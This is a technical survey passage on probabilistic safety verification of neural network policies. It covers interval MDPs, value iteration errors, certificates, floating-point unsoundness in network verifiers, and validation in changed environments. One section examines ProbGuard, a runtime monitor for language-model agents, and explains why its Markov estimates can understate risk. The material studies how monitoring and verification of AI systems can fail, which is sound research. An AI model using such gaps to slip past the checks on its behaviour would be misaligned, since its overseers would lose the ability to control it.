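With 300 occurrences in 1,000 samples, the starting interval shrinks to [0.297, 0.307], which is too narrow for a confidence interval. If the true probability is 0.3, the measured frequency has a standard deviation of 0.0145, and an interval computed this way contains 0.3 in only about a quarter of data sets. The width shrinks as 1/N but the sampling error only as 1/√N, so the intervals miss the true value more often as data accumulate, even though they converge to it. Suilen and colleagues claim a correctness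 guarantee only for the Hoeffding intervals. In their experiments, policies from the linearly updating intervals usually did at least as well as predicted.

These intervals have the advantage that they can adapt when the system's probabilities change. In one experiment, the system has to move along a chain of 30 states. One action advances it with probability 0.95 and otherwise sends it back to the start, while another advances it with probability only 0.05. After between 100 and 100,000 runs, the experimenters swapped the two actions' probabilities without signalling the change to the program. Of the methods they compared, only the one using linearly updating intervals found the best policy both before and after the swap.

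For this experiment they capped *n* so that old data could not outweigh new data forever. Suppose an action succeeded in 9,500 of 10,000 trials before the swap and in only 5 of 100 after it. The overall frequency is still 0.94, but if the old data count as only 100 samples, the estimate drops to 0.5. A lower cap led to faster adaptation. Suilen and colleagues left the Hoeffding intervals out of the test because their guarantees "lose all meaning" when the distribution changes.

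### Distilled models

Both of these methods need abstract states defined in advance. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) presents a method that learns the states as well. The method records runs of a trained policy in an unknown environment. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data, assigns each state a short binary code, and the codes become the states of an abstract MDP. The method also learns the MDP's transition probabilities and trains a simplified, *distilled* policy that takes only the code as input. Standard verification tools can then analyze this policy in the abstract MDP.

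The abstract MDP isn't an over-approximation, so results verified on it need an error bound. Let L be the average distance between the true distribution of the next code and the one the model predicts. For one state and action, the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of codes. The average is over the states that the distilled policy visits in the long run. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the failure values in the model and the environment differ by at most γL/(1 − γ) on average over the same states, where γ is a discount factor below 1 and a failure after *t* steps counts as γᵗ instead of 1.

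The formula adds up the model's possible errors at every future step, with weights γ, γ² and so on. With γ = 0.99 the weights sum to 99, so an L of 0.001 limits the average difference to about 0.1, and an L of 0.01 limits it to 0.99, which is useless for a probability. A lower γ makes the sum smaller but discounts late failures more heavily. Even with γ = 0.99, a failure after 100 steps has a weight of only 0.37.

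Nobody can compute L directly in an unknown environment, but samples can give an upper limit. At each step, the program records 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the code that came next, then averages these numbers. For a perfect model of a fair coin toss, L is 0 but the average is 0.5, which would make the bound 49.5. This limit is therefore informative only if the next code is almost always predictable. Measuring the average to within 0.001 at 99% confidence takes about 3 million steps, and the remaining error adds 0.1 to the bound.

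Checking after training is necessary because training minimizes a different measure of distance. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing this measure does not necessarily secure the guarantee, though they found it a good substitute in practice.

The cart-pole experiment compared two ways of sampling past experience for training. When the program sampled uniformly, the autoencoder ended up using only two codes. More codes stayed in use when the program favored experience whose codes had been rare so far.

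A model with two codes can still pass the check. Suppose one code means "upright" and the other "fallen", and the pole falls once in 1,000 steps. A model that always predicts "upright" with probability 0.999 has a measured loss of about 0.002 and a bound of about 0.2, but it contains no information about which upright poles are about to fall. This bound holds on average, whereas Bacci and Parker's covers the worst start state. A version for individual states divides the bound by how often the policy visits the state. Dangerous states are often rare, and for a state visited once in 10,000 steps, the bound becomes 10,000 times as large.

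### Independent samples from a fixed distribution

All these confidence levels assume independent samples. Successive measurements from one run are often dependent, because a gust that is strong now will probably still be strong a moment later. If each gust lasts 10 steps, 1,000 successive measurements contain roughly as much information as 100 independent ones, and the half-width for 100 transitions rises from 0.07 to about 0.22. Delgrange and colleagues' figure of 3 million steps also comes from a formula for independent samples, so a single long run may need more.

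Lasting gusts also violate an assumption of the model itself. Badings and colleagues assume that the noise at each step is independent of earlier noise, and call this reasonable in practice. If strong gusts come in series, they can push the drone towards an obstacle several times in a row much more often than the model predicts. Collecting the samples independently, for instance on different days, would make the intervals correct for a single step but would not fix the multi-step bound.

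The distribution must also stay the same between data collection and use. A motor that stuck in 1 of 1,000 trials when new may stick in 1 of 100 after a year, and 99.9999% confidence in the old figure is then irrelevant. Moving to a new environment can change the distribution suddenly, which is the case that Peper and colleagues' validation method addresses.

### Models of language-model agents

The third assumption is that the state description makes the process Markov, meaning that once the current state is known, nothing else about the past affects what happens next. Physics gives good reason to think that four numbers are enough to describe the state of a pole on a cart. The assumption is much harder to defend for agents that use a large language model to choose their actions, because the model's output may depend on any part of the conversation so far.

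*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) fits a Markov chain to recorded runs of such agents. Experts choose a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is an abstract state, and the program estimates the transition probabilities by counting transitions in the runs. While the agent works, a monitor computes the probability that the agent will stay safe, given its current abstract state, and intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold.

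In Wang, Wei and colleagues' household example, the agent went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 cases, a frequency of 0.17. Hoeffding's inequality at 99% confidence gives an interval of ±0.12 for this one transition. More recorded runs would narrow the interval, but they would not justify the Markov assumption, which conflicts with the paper's description of an agent as choosing its actions based on the interaction history.

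This can matter a lot in the stove example. Suppose that leaving the stove on unattended for 10 minutes counts as unsafe, and that the agent leaves the kitchen in each of 1,000 recorded runs. In 900 of them, it returns at the first opportunity, one minute later. In the other 100, a long new request has pushed the stove out of its attention, and the agent stays away for all 10 minutes. The true probability of an unsafe outcome is 0.1.

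A program that counts minute by minute finds 900 returns and 1,000 cases of staying away, so it estimates the probability of staying away for another minute at 1,000/1,900, or 0.53. In the Markov chain, the probability of 10 such minutes in a row is therefore 0.53¹⁰, or about 0.002, which is about a sixtieth of the true value. A million runs would give the same estimate with a narrower interval. The estimate averages over two situations that the abstract state merges, and Schmidt and colleagues showed that an average over merged states gives neither an upper nor a lower bound.

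Adding the minutes since the agent left the kitchen to the state would fix this example. The estimated probability that the agent stays away would then be 0.1 after the first minute and 1 after each later minute. But a conversation can affect an agent in many other ways, and a state that recorded the whole conversation would almost never occur twice, so there would be too few repeated transitions to estimate probabilities from. The sound alternative is a probability interval that covers every possible history, which may have to run from close to 0 up to 1.

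ProbGuard can be useful as a warning system even if its probabilities are wrong, because a monitor only needs to assign lower numbers to more dangerous situations. In the household tests, re-prompting the agent after a warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. A stricter version that stopped the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but completed fewer tasks. In simulated traffic, with a threshold that caused no false alarms, the monitor warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation.

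These results come from comparing the agent's behaviour with and without the monitor, so they don't depend on the Markov assumption. They also don't show that an agent with a computed safety probability of 0.95 stays safe in 95% of cases. Testing that would require grouping many situations by their computed probability and counting how often the agent stayed safe in each group. The monitor would have to avoid prompting the agent during the count, because each new prompt becomes part of the history the agent responds to.

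## Tests of verification software

Theorem 1 is about exact numbers, but a program with finite precision computed the bound of 0.031. If the computation contains an error, the theorem is still correct, but 0.031 may not be a bound. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists four sources of error in programs that solve MDPs: ordinary bugs, algorithms that lack the guarantee their designers assumed, rounding, and faults in third-party components such as optimization solvers.

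### Value iteration that stops too early

A *probabilistic model checker* is a program that computes probabilities in Markov chains and MDPs. For an unlimited horizon, the standard method is *value iteration*, which applies the recursive rule for horizon 1, then 2, then 3, until the values hardly change. (Robust value iteration does the same for interval MDPs.)

Suppose a state leads to failure with probability 0.001, to permanent safety with probability 0.001, and otherwise back to itself. Failure and safety are equally likely, so the true probability of ever failing is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0 and gives 0.001 after one round and 0.001998 after two. A program that stops when successive values differ by less than 0.001 returns about 0.002 after the second round.

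The tolerance of 0.001 limits only the last change in the value, not the error in the result. In this example, the remaining error is always 499 times the last change. With a tolerance of one in a million, the program runs for 3,452 rounds and returns about 0.4995. If failure and safety each had a probability of one in ten million per step, the program would stop after the first round even with this tolerance and return 0.0000001, although the true value would still be 0.5.

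Stopping value iteration early is dangerous when computing a probability of failure, because the iteration starts from 0 and approaches the true value from below, so the result is too low. Stopping early is harmless for a guarantee of success, such as reaching a target area, because a value that is too low is still a valid lower bound.

Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, tested PRISM and Storm, two widely used model checkers that used value iteration by default at the time. The test was a small MDP in which the maximum probability of reaching a certain state is 0.75. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, both tools returned 0.7248. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ improved the result to 0.7497, but the output did not show how large the error was.

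Bacci and Parker's bounds avoid this problem because they have a finite horizon. Round *k* gives the probability of failure within *k* steps, so 0.001998 is the correct answer for a horizon of 2. For a horizon of 7, the program runs 7 rounds and needs no convergence test.

### Iterating from both sides

Haddad and Monmege showed in 2014 that value iteration with this stopping rule can be badly wrong, and proposed running it twice. One run starts at 0 and the other at 1 in every state whose value is not yet known. The true value always lies between the two runs, so the program can safely stop once they are close. In the example, the runs give 0.002 and 0.998 after two rounds, which barely narrows the range, and about 0.4995 and 0.5005 after 3,451 rounds. The method is called *interval iteration*, after the interval between the two runs, and it also works for models without probability intervals.

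The upper run can get stuck. Suppose an adversary can either wait, which leaves the state unchanged, or act, which leads to failure with probability 0.3 and otherwise to safety. The maximum failure probability is 0.3, but the upper run starts at 1 and waiting keeps it there in every round, so the upper bound is valid but useless. Tools therefore first find such loops and merge each into a single state without the option to wait.

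Interval iteration can also be slow. On Quatmann and Katoen's small MDP, PRISM and Storm needed roughly 300,000 rounds. Quatmann and Katoen proposed a faster method, which divides the failure probability into the part within *k* steps and the part after them:

1. Let *u* be the highest probability of ever failing from any undecided state, meaning a state from which both failure and permanent safety are still possible.
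2. From the state with this probability, let *a* be the probability of failing within *k* steps and *b* the probability of still being undecided after them.
3. An undecided state fails later with probability at most *u*, so u ≤ a + b·u, which gives u ≤ a/(1 − b).

In the example, a = 0.001 and b = 0.998 after one step, so *u* is at most 0.001/0.002 = 0.5. The same argument with the inequality reversed shows that the lowest probability is at least 0.5. There is only one undecided state, so the method finds the exact answer in one round. With several undecided states, the worst one is unknown, so the program takes the highest value of a/(1 − b) among them. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) gives another Markov chain for which interval iteration needs 682 rounds and this method needs one. The gain is usually much smaller. Quatmann and Katoen measured an average speed-up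 of about 20% on their benchmarks.

The repair also contained a mistake. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) report that the published pseudocode for Quatmann and Katoen's method has a subtle omission, which shows up on only 1 of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set. They also mention that an implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards in the model checker mcsta never converges on some inputs.

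### Rounding

Finite-horizon calculations still involve rounding. Most programs use double-precision floating-point numbers, which have about 16 significant digits, and round the result of each operation to the nearest such number. An upper bound can therefore be slightly too low.

In a Markov chain with at most ten successors per state, rounding changes a 7-step failure probability by less than one part in 10¹⁴, which is far too little to turn 0.032 into 0.031. Rounding can still reverse the answer to a yes-or-no question, for example when the true probability is just above a threshold and the program rounds it down to exactly that threshold.

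Rounding is a greater risk when the program builds the abstract model. If the program rounds an edge of a successor box inwards, the true next state may lie just outside the box, and Theorem 1 no longer applies. Rounding every edge outwards prevents this.

The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic lets a program choose the direction of rounding. A program that rounds every operation up when computing an upper bound, and down when computing a lower bound, gets sound results without estimating the size of the rounding errors. Kohlen and colleagues proved this for a complete implementation of interval iteration. They wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The proof covers everything from the definition of an MDP to low-level code that a standard compiler can translate for the processor.

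Some operations need extra conditions. For instance, −2 is a lower bound for 1, but (−2) × (−2) = 4 is not a lower bound for 1 × 1, so the proof allows only non-negative numbers. Two lower bounds are also not enough for a comparison. If *x* is at least 3 and *y* is at least 4, either could be larger. To show that *x* is at most *y*, the program has to compare an upper bound for *x* with a lower bound for *y*.

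Kohlen and colleagues put their code into mcsta and ran it on 49 benchmark problems, whose models have between a million and a hundred million states. The code was about as fast as the unverified versions. In all 49 cases the two rounded sequences came within one millionth of each other, although the proof does not guarantee that they meet, because outward rounding can keep them apart.

### Certificates

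An alternative to verifying a large program is to have it produce evidence that a much simpler program can check. Chatterjee and colleagues developed such evidence, called *certificates*, for MDPs. A certificate for an upper bound on the failure probability lists one claimed bound for each state. The checker applies one round of value iteration to the list and accepts it if no number rises.

One round of value iteration is enough to check the claimed bounds. Value iteration can start from 0, which is at or below every claimed bound. Higher inputs to a round never produce lower outputs, so if one round does not raise any of the claimed bounds, the values that started from 0 can never exceed them. Those values converge to the true probabilities, so the true probabilities can't exceed the claimed bounds either.

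In the earlier example, one round turns a value *x* into 0.001 + 0.998x. The checker would treat different claims like this:

| Claimed upper bound | After one round | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.002996 | rejected |
| 0.4999999 | 0.4999999002 | rejected |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | accepted |
| 0.6 | 0.5998 | accepted |

The checker catches the stopping error immediately. It also rejects a value only one ten-millionth too low, so rounding errors like those in interval iteration can invalidate a certificate. The claim of 0.6 is loose but correct.

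A lower bound needs more evidence. If a state always leads back to itself, a claimed lower bound of 1 on its failure probability stays at 1 after one round. A checker that only required the numbers not to fall would accept this claim, although the system never fails from that state. For a Markov chain, the certificate therefore also gives each state with a positive lower bound a whole number, which must be at least the length of the shortest path to failure. The checker can confirm these numbers by comparing neighbouring states.

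Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and proved in Isabelle/HOL that a separate checker, which calculates with exact fractions, accepts only correct ones. Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates because of rounding. The best floating-point variant rounded outwards and mixed 5% of each old value into the new one, which keeps the values moving steadily in one direction. This variant and a method that uses exact fractions throughout together solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems. The checks also helped the developers find bugs in their new code.

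Producing a certificate with the exact method usually took at most twice as long as solving the problem without one. The checker needed a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for up to a million. Above ten million states, the program usually ran out of time before it could produce a certificate. Even the largest of Bacci and Parker's abstractions is well below that size. For a finite horizon, though, a certificate offers little advantage, since a checker can repeat the *k* rounds with exact fractions.

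*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the approach to combinations of requirements on infinite runs, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (2026) presents an Isabelle formalization of another technique for analyzing Markov models.

Both verified programs take the MDP as given. Storm builds it from a description written by the user, and neither this step nor the code that passes the model to the checker is verified. In mcsta, the code that reads the model and merges the loops is also unverified. For a neural policy, the MDP is itself an abstraction. A certificate can prove that 0.031 is correct for the abstract model, but not that this model meets the conditions of Theorem 1. Whether it does depends partly on the program that computes bounds on the neural network's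 output.

### Verifiers for neural networks

Researchers have mostly tested such programs on image classifiers. The verifier has to prove that a small change to an image can't change the class the network assigns. For example, each pixel's brightness might change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A sound verifier never confirms a false claim, and a *complete* one also confirms every true claim.

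Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can make a verifier's claims false. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer linear programming, the same type of optimization that Bacci and Parker use to enclose the policy network's scores. For each of several PyTorch implementations of the same network, they found pairs of nearly identical images that the implementation classified differently, even though MIPVerify had ruled this out.

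Jia and Rinard found these pairs by looking for images that MIPVerify only just accepted. For such images, the scores of the two leading classes can be so close that a rounding error determines which is higher. Each implementation rounds differently, so each had its own counterexamples. They also constructed networks for which another verifier, CROWN, gave wrong results.

Slightly stricter settings might have prevented some of these errors, but Jia and Rinard argue that such settings cannot protect against someone who deliberately searches for errors. They call for verifiers that account for the floating-point arithmetic of both the verifier and the network. Some verifiers already did this at the time. Solvers that handle floating-point numbers exactly were possible in principle, but network verifiers did not use them because they were too slow.

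### The exact network and the deployed one

Even a verifier that makes no rounding errors of its own may be analyzing the network in exact arithmetic rather than the program that is deployed. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds hold for the network's output in exact arithmetic, and *practically sound* if they hold for every output that the deployed program can produce on its actual hardware and software.

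These outputs can differ because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order in which the numbers are added. In double precision, the next number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, and subtracting 2⁵³ then gives 0. Subtracting 2⁵³ from 2⁵³ before adding 1 gives 1. The result also depends on the precision used. Evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

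Each neuron in a neural network adds many numbers. Graphics processors perform these additions in parallel, and their order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. The order can also change between runs. The deployed network may therefore produce different outputs for the same input.

Interval arithmetic gives valid bounds for the deployed program if it adds in the same order and at the same precision as the program. If the order can vary, the bounds may not be valid. In the example with 2⁵³, suppose the verifier subtracts before it adds 1. Every intermediate result is exact, so its interval contains only 1, but a program that adds 1 first gets 0. Szász and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every fixed rounding mode. More advanced methods that track how a network's values depend on each other have the same weakness, because they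 treat a plain sum of constants in much the same way.

A verifier could look for the orders of addition that give the lowest and highest results, but simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find them. Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard, which would mean that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

Existing verifiers were tested on altered versions of a public network that recognizes handwritten digits. These versions have a normal accuracy of 98.11% in some computing environments, but only 0.11% in others. For some versions, the accuracy depends on the precision of the arithmetic, and for others it depends on the order of additions.

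The three versions that react to order were tested in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, CPU or GPU, and batches of 1 or 10 images. The first version malfunctioned in five environments, the second in one and the third in none. With PyTorch on a GPU, the first version misclassified nearly every image in batches of one but worked normally in batches of ten, so an engineer who tested only batches of ten would have missed the fault.

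They then gave the altered networks to eight verifiers. A practically sound verifier should refuse to confirm that the classifications are robust, because the network can behave differently once deployed. The results for 100 test images were:

| Verifiers | Reacts to precision | Reacts to order, version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | detected | missed | missed |
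| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | detected | detected | missed |

None of the eight verifiers is practically sound. Szász and colleagues attribute the detections of version 2 to luck, such as a verifier happening to use wider intervals or a different order of additions.

The failures on version 3 are open to debate, because version 3 never misbehaved in any of the eight environments. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should cover all possible orders, since it is very hard to determine which ones a complex system might use. The failures on precision don't depend on this argument, because those networks misbehaved in ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit calculations.

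They also compared their results with those of an earlier attack by Zombori and colleagues, which exploits rounding errors inside the verifier. That attack worked on MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, but not on β-CROWN (in its 64-bit version), GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly or DeepZ. Only verifiers that use an optimization solver were vulnerable. Bacci and Parker's 2022 method also uses such a solver, so the attack is relevant to it, but none of these tests covered their program.

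### Restoring the guarantee

A processor's arithmetic, unlike a car's motion on a road, has an exact mathematical definition, so a proof can account for any difference the arithmetic causes between the concrete model and the deployed policy.

One way to make a verifier practically sound is to specify the platform completely, including the precision, rounding and order of additions, and have the verifier follow them exactly. This is realistic for networks as small as those in the 2020 experiments, which a single processor core can evaluate in a fixed order. The guarantee covers only that configuration. A new library version or a move to a graphics processor may change the order of additions, so the engineer would have to check the guarantee again.

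Another way is to use fixed-point arithmetic, in which all numbers have the same spacing, such as 0.001. Sums are then exact in any order unless a result exceeds the largest available number. Multiplication still requires rounding, but the error is never larger than the spacing. Szász and colleagues mention this as a route to practical soundness, and Jia and Rinard recommend *quantized* networks, which use a limited set of values, for the same reason. The verifier must analyze the quantized network itself, because rounding the weights to 8 bits after verification produces a different policy from the one verified.

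A verifier can also cover every possible order of addition by adding a margin. By a standard result in numerical analysis, the rounding error of a sum of *n* numbers in double precision is at most about (n − 1) × 2⁻⁵³ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order. In the example with 2⁵³, this gives a margin of about 4 around the exact result of 1, which is wide enough to include the 0 that the interval missed. For a neuron that adds 64 numbers whose absolute values sum to 100, the margin is less than 10⁻¹². The verifier must also carry these margins through later layers and allow for rounding in the other operations.

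For a policy that chooses at random, such small errors hardly affect the final bound. Suppose rounding changes each action's score by at most one millionth. Each action's softmax probability then changes by at most half a millionth, so the failure probability over 7 steps changes by at most 3.5 millionths. The cruise-control bound would rise from 0.031 to 0.0310035.

A deterministic policy is more sensitive to rounding errors. Where its scores for braking and accelerating are nearly equal, a tiny error can switch the policy from one action to the other. The verifier can allow for this by making the pieces for the two actions overlap slightly, so that the adversary may choose either action near the boundary.

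## Trials in new environments and on hardware

For the same cruise-control policy, the loosest abstraction gave a bound of 0.62 and the tightest gave 0.031. The difference of 0.589 comes from how the verifier groups states, and nothing makes it larger where the model is wrong. An engineer who distrusts the model therefore can't rely on quoting 0.62 for a real car to account for whatever the model omits.

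### Slack is not a safety margin

In the earlier model with the states a₁ and a₂, the system fails from a₁ with probability 0.1 and is permanently safe once it reaches a₂. Suppose that on the real machine, the probability of failure in a₁ is 0.15:

| | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bound with separate states | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bound with merged states | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Real failure probability from a₁ | 0.15 | 0.15 |

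The bound with separate states is exact for the model but too low for the machine. The bound with merged states is high enough for the machine over two steps, but only by coincidence. Over one step it is also too low, because merging does not raise the bound in the first step. If the real probability were 0.2, all four bounds would be too low.

A tighter abstraction removes this accidental protection, even though the machine hasn't changed. Slack also can't help when the omitted behaviour makes failure certain. If the front car brakes hard enough, a crash is unavoidable from some starting states, so bounds of 0.62 and 0.031 are both wrong.

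An engineer who expects the machine to differ from the model can instead widen the intervals on purpose. Suppose tests suggest that the failure probability in a₁ is between 0.05 and 0.15. With this interval and separate states, the bound is 0.15 at every horizon. By Theorem 1, this bound holds for every machine whose failure probability lies in the interval and which otherwise behaves as modelled. Refinement does not remove this margin. If later tests suggest a probability of 0.17, the engineer knows that the guarantee no longer applies.

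The two kinds of interval look the same in an interval MDP, so a reader has to check where each one came from. In Bacci and Parker's 2022 model, the range for braking comes only from the policy and does not account for brakes that sometimes fail to respond.

### Checking a model against a new environment

Cameras are a common source of model error, because lighting, weather and dirt change what a neural network reads from an image. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which a network estimates the state from an image and the policy chooses an action based on the estimate. Known equations then give the next state. All the randomness is in the estimates, and the environment determines how likely each error is.

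1. The program divides the states and the estimates into tiles. The experimenters place the system in each state tile many times and record where the estimates fall.
2. The program turns the counts into Clopper–Pearson intervals and works out which tiles the system can reach next. The result is an interval MDP.
3. The model checker PRISM computes β, an upper bound on the probability of failure.
4. The experimenters collect new data in the environment where the policy will run. From these, the program computes 1 − γ, the probability that the new environment lies within the intervals.

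Unlike the confidence 1 − α in the original data, 1 − γ is the probability of a hypothesis. It therefore needs a prior, a probability for each possible distribution of estimates before any new data arrive. Peper and colleagues treat all distributions as equally likely.

As a simplified example, suppose the estimate in one tile is either right or wrong, and the model allows the probability of a wrong estimate to be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. If the network is wrong on 20 of 100 new images, 1 − γ for this tile is about 0.98. With 30 wrong estimates it is 0.48, and with 40 it is about 0.015.

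### The waypoint task

In the first experiment, a simulated agent starts at (0, 0) and must come within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) in fewer than 100 steps, without hitting a barrier at x = 12 or y = 12. The agent knows its own position but receives noisy estimates of the waypoint's. The abstraction has 576 state tiles, with 200 estimates collected in each.

To create new environments, Peper and colleagues added a constant offset to the estimates. They then collected 1,000 runs for each data set:

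| Offset | Data sets | Share of runs that failed | 1 − γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.000 | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 to 2.60 | 6 | 0.50 to 0.74 | 0.00 |
| 2.70 to 3.00 | 4 | 0.82 to 0.98 | 0.00 |

For this comparison β was 0.42, so nearly all of the bound is slack in the unchanged environment. In a separate test, reducing the tile width from 1 unit to half a unit lowered β from 0.96 to 0.0002. Elsewhere the paper gives a β of 0.31 for half-unit tiles and a start at (0, 0), but it doesn't explain what else differed between these runs.

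The validation separates the changed environments from the unchanged one perfectly, but these were easy cases. Peper and colleagues counted an environment as changed only if its measured success rate was clearly below the range that PRISM had computed. They left out offsets between 0 and 2.45 because they could not classify them conclusively. An engineer would most need help with these offsets, which a slightly misaligned camera could cause.

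The reported 1 − γ is also a median over the tiles, whereas the theorem requires the new environment to lie within the intervals in every tile. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with few data points have very low values, which would dominate a minimum. But if the agent visits 100 tiles and half of them have a value of 0.78 or less, the probability that all 100 lie within their intervals is at most 0.78⁵⁰, or about 0.000004, because the program updates each tile separately. The median is useful as a score for detecting change, but it can't serve as the probability that β holds.

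The original intervals have a similar problem. The printed algorithm divides α among the estimate tiles but not among the state tiles, so with α = 0.05, an average of up to 29 of the 576 state tiles could have wrong intervals. For 95% confidence in the whole model, each state tile would need an error rate of about 0.00009.

### Outside the model but safe

A value of 1 − γ near 0 means that the proof gives no useful guarantee for the new environment, but it isn't evidence of danger. For example, if the agent had a perfect sensor, its estimate of the waypoint would always be correct. The correct estimate would then have probability 1, far above the model's upper limit, so the validation would fail even though the agent would walk straight to the waypoint every time.

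Every changed environment in the table has a high failure rate because Peper and colleagues selected the environments by failure rate. The results therefore don't show how often the method would reject a safe system.

After a failed validation, an engineer can build new intervals from the new data and run the verification again. If the new β is low enough, the policy meets the requirement in the new environment too, with the same confidence as before.

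### The mountain car

The second experiment uses a standard reinforcement learning task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A neural network estimates the car's position from a picture, and the policy receives this estimate and the exact velocity. The experimenters added random noise to the pictures. In one example, noise at the level used for the model threw the estimate off by 0.25 units on a track 1.8 units long.

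The abstraction has 1,008 tiles, with 100 pictures for each. Peper and colleagues report that the car reaches the goal at position 0.45 within 200 steps with a probability of at least 0.9991 when it starts at position 0.2 with a velocity of 0.07 or at position 0.3 with a velocity of 0.06.

These starts hardly test the camera. Under the task's standard equations of motion, a car that starts at 0.2 with velocity 0.07 passes 0.45 after four steps even if the policy pushes it backwards every time, and from the other start it takes three. The true probability of success is therefore 1 from both, whatever images the network receives. In the ordinary version of the task, the car starts at rest near the bottom of the valley, where success does depend on the policy's actions.

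The construction can also miss transitions, because the program finds the possible next states by applying the policy and the equations only at the corners of each tile. If the policy pushes left for estimates at both edges of a tile and right for some in the middle, the program misses the push to the right. The successor region may then be too small, which would violate the first condition of Theorem 1. In the tests, the abstraction covered all the recorded runs, but that doesn't rule out a missing transition elsewhere.

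For validation, Peper and colleagues collected 50 more runs at the same noise level. They varied α from 0.001 to 0.3 and found, as expected, that wider intervals made the new data more likely to fit but weakened the safety bound. They report no mountain-car results for a changed environment, so only the waypoint task provides evidence that the method detects change.

### Detection rates that vary within a tile

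Confidence intervals of this kind describe a network's average behaviour in a tile, but the network can perform better at one edge of the tile than at the other. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for an emergency braking system, in which a car approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes only when a neural network detects the obstacle.

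In one simulation, the probability of detection rises from 0.38 at 40 metres to 0.62 at 30 metres. If the model uses a single tile for this range, a large data set gives a narrow interval around 0.5, which contains the average probability but not the probability at either end. An adversary restricted to this interval can't choose a probability as low as 0.38, so the model understates how often the network misses the obstacle at 40 metres.

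Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to the detection data and widen each tile's interval on both sides by the amount the curve changes across that tile. Here the change is about 0.24, so the interval becomes roughly 0.26 to 0.74. Larger tiles contain more data and have narrower confidence intervals, but they need more widening. The proof assumes that the curve changes at least as much as the true detection probability does. Cleaveland and colleagues say this assumption largely held in their experiments and leave its theoretical study to future work.

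They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They built the models from 181,000 images, recorded in 500 runs at 6 metres per second. In another 500 runs, the car started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second with the braking system active, and 330 of these runs ended in a crash. The true probability of a crash is therefore between 0.62 and 0.70 with 95% confidence. They compared this with the range of probabilities that each model allowed:

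| Model | Did its range contain the measured one? |
|---|---|
| Measured frequencies taken as exact | never |
| Confidence intervals without widening | only with small tiles |
| Confidence intervals from the fitted curve | not with small tiles |
| Confidence intervals with widening | with every tile size tested |

This is a stronger test than a comparison of bounds, because the crash runs were not used to build the models. It also shows that a conservative model can correctly describe a dangerous system. But both rounds used the same simulator, obstacle and network, so the test provides little evidence about a different car or a rainy evening. The images are also not independent, because each run supplied about 360 in sequence.

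### Verifying with generated images

The detector in the braking system outputs only yes or no. When a policy steers directly from an image, the verifier needs a description of all the images the policy might receive. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), no established mathematical method exists for describing the wide range of real images a system might encounter.

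Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a second neural network. They trained this generator to produce runway images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two free variables for other differences between images, such as which part of a painted dash is visible. The generator's output goes straight into the controller, and existing tools can verify the combined network, which has four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

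The result is a yes-or-no guarantee for a small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, it stays on the runway. If it starts with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and remains there.

This guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce, so a generator that omits difficult images makes the guarantee easier to obtain. Katz and colleagues trained one generator that produced only views between the dashes of the centre line, and rejected it after measuring how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. The generator they kept sometimes produced distorted images when either of its two free variables was close to the end of its range. They cut both ranges from ±1 to ±0.8 before the final verification, which excluded 36%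 of the combinations. By their distance measure, the generator still matched the training images about as well as before.

The measure is limited evidence about a real runway for two reasons. First, all 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and showed the same 200 metres of runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. Second, a real image can be close to a generated one and still make the controller steer differently. To cover such images, the verifier would have to include every image within some distance of a generated one.

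### Measuring the gap on real robots

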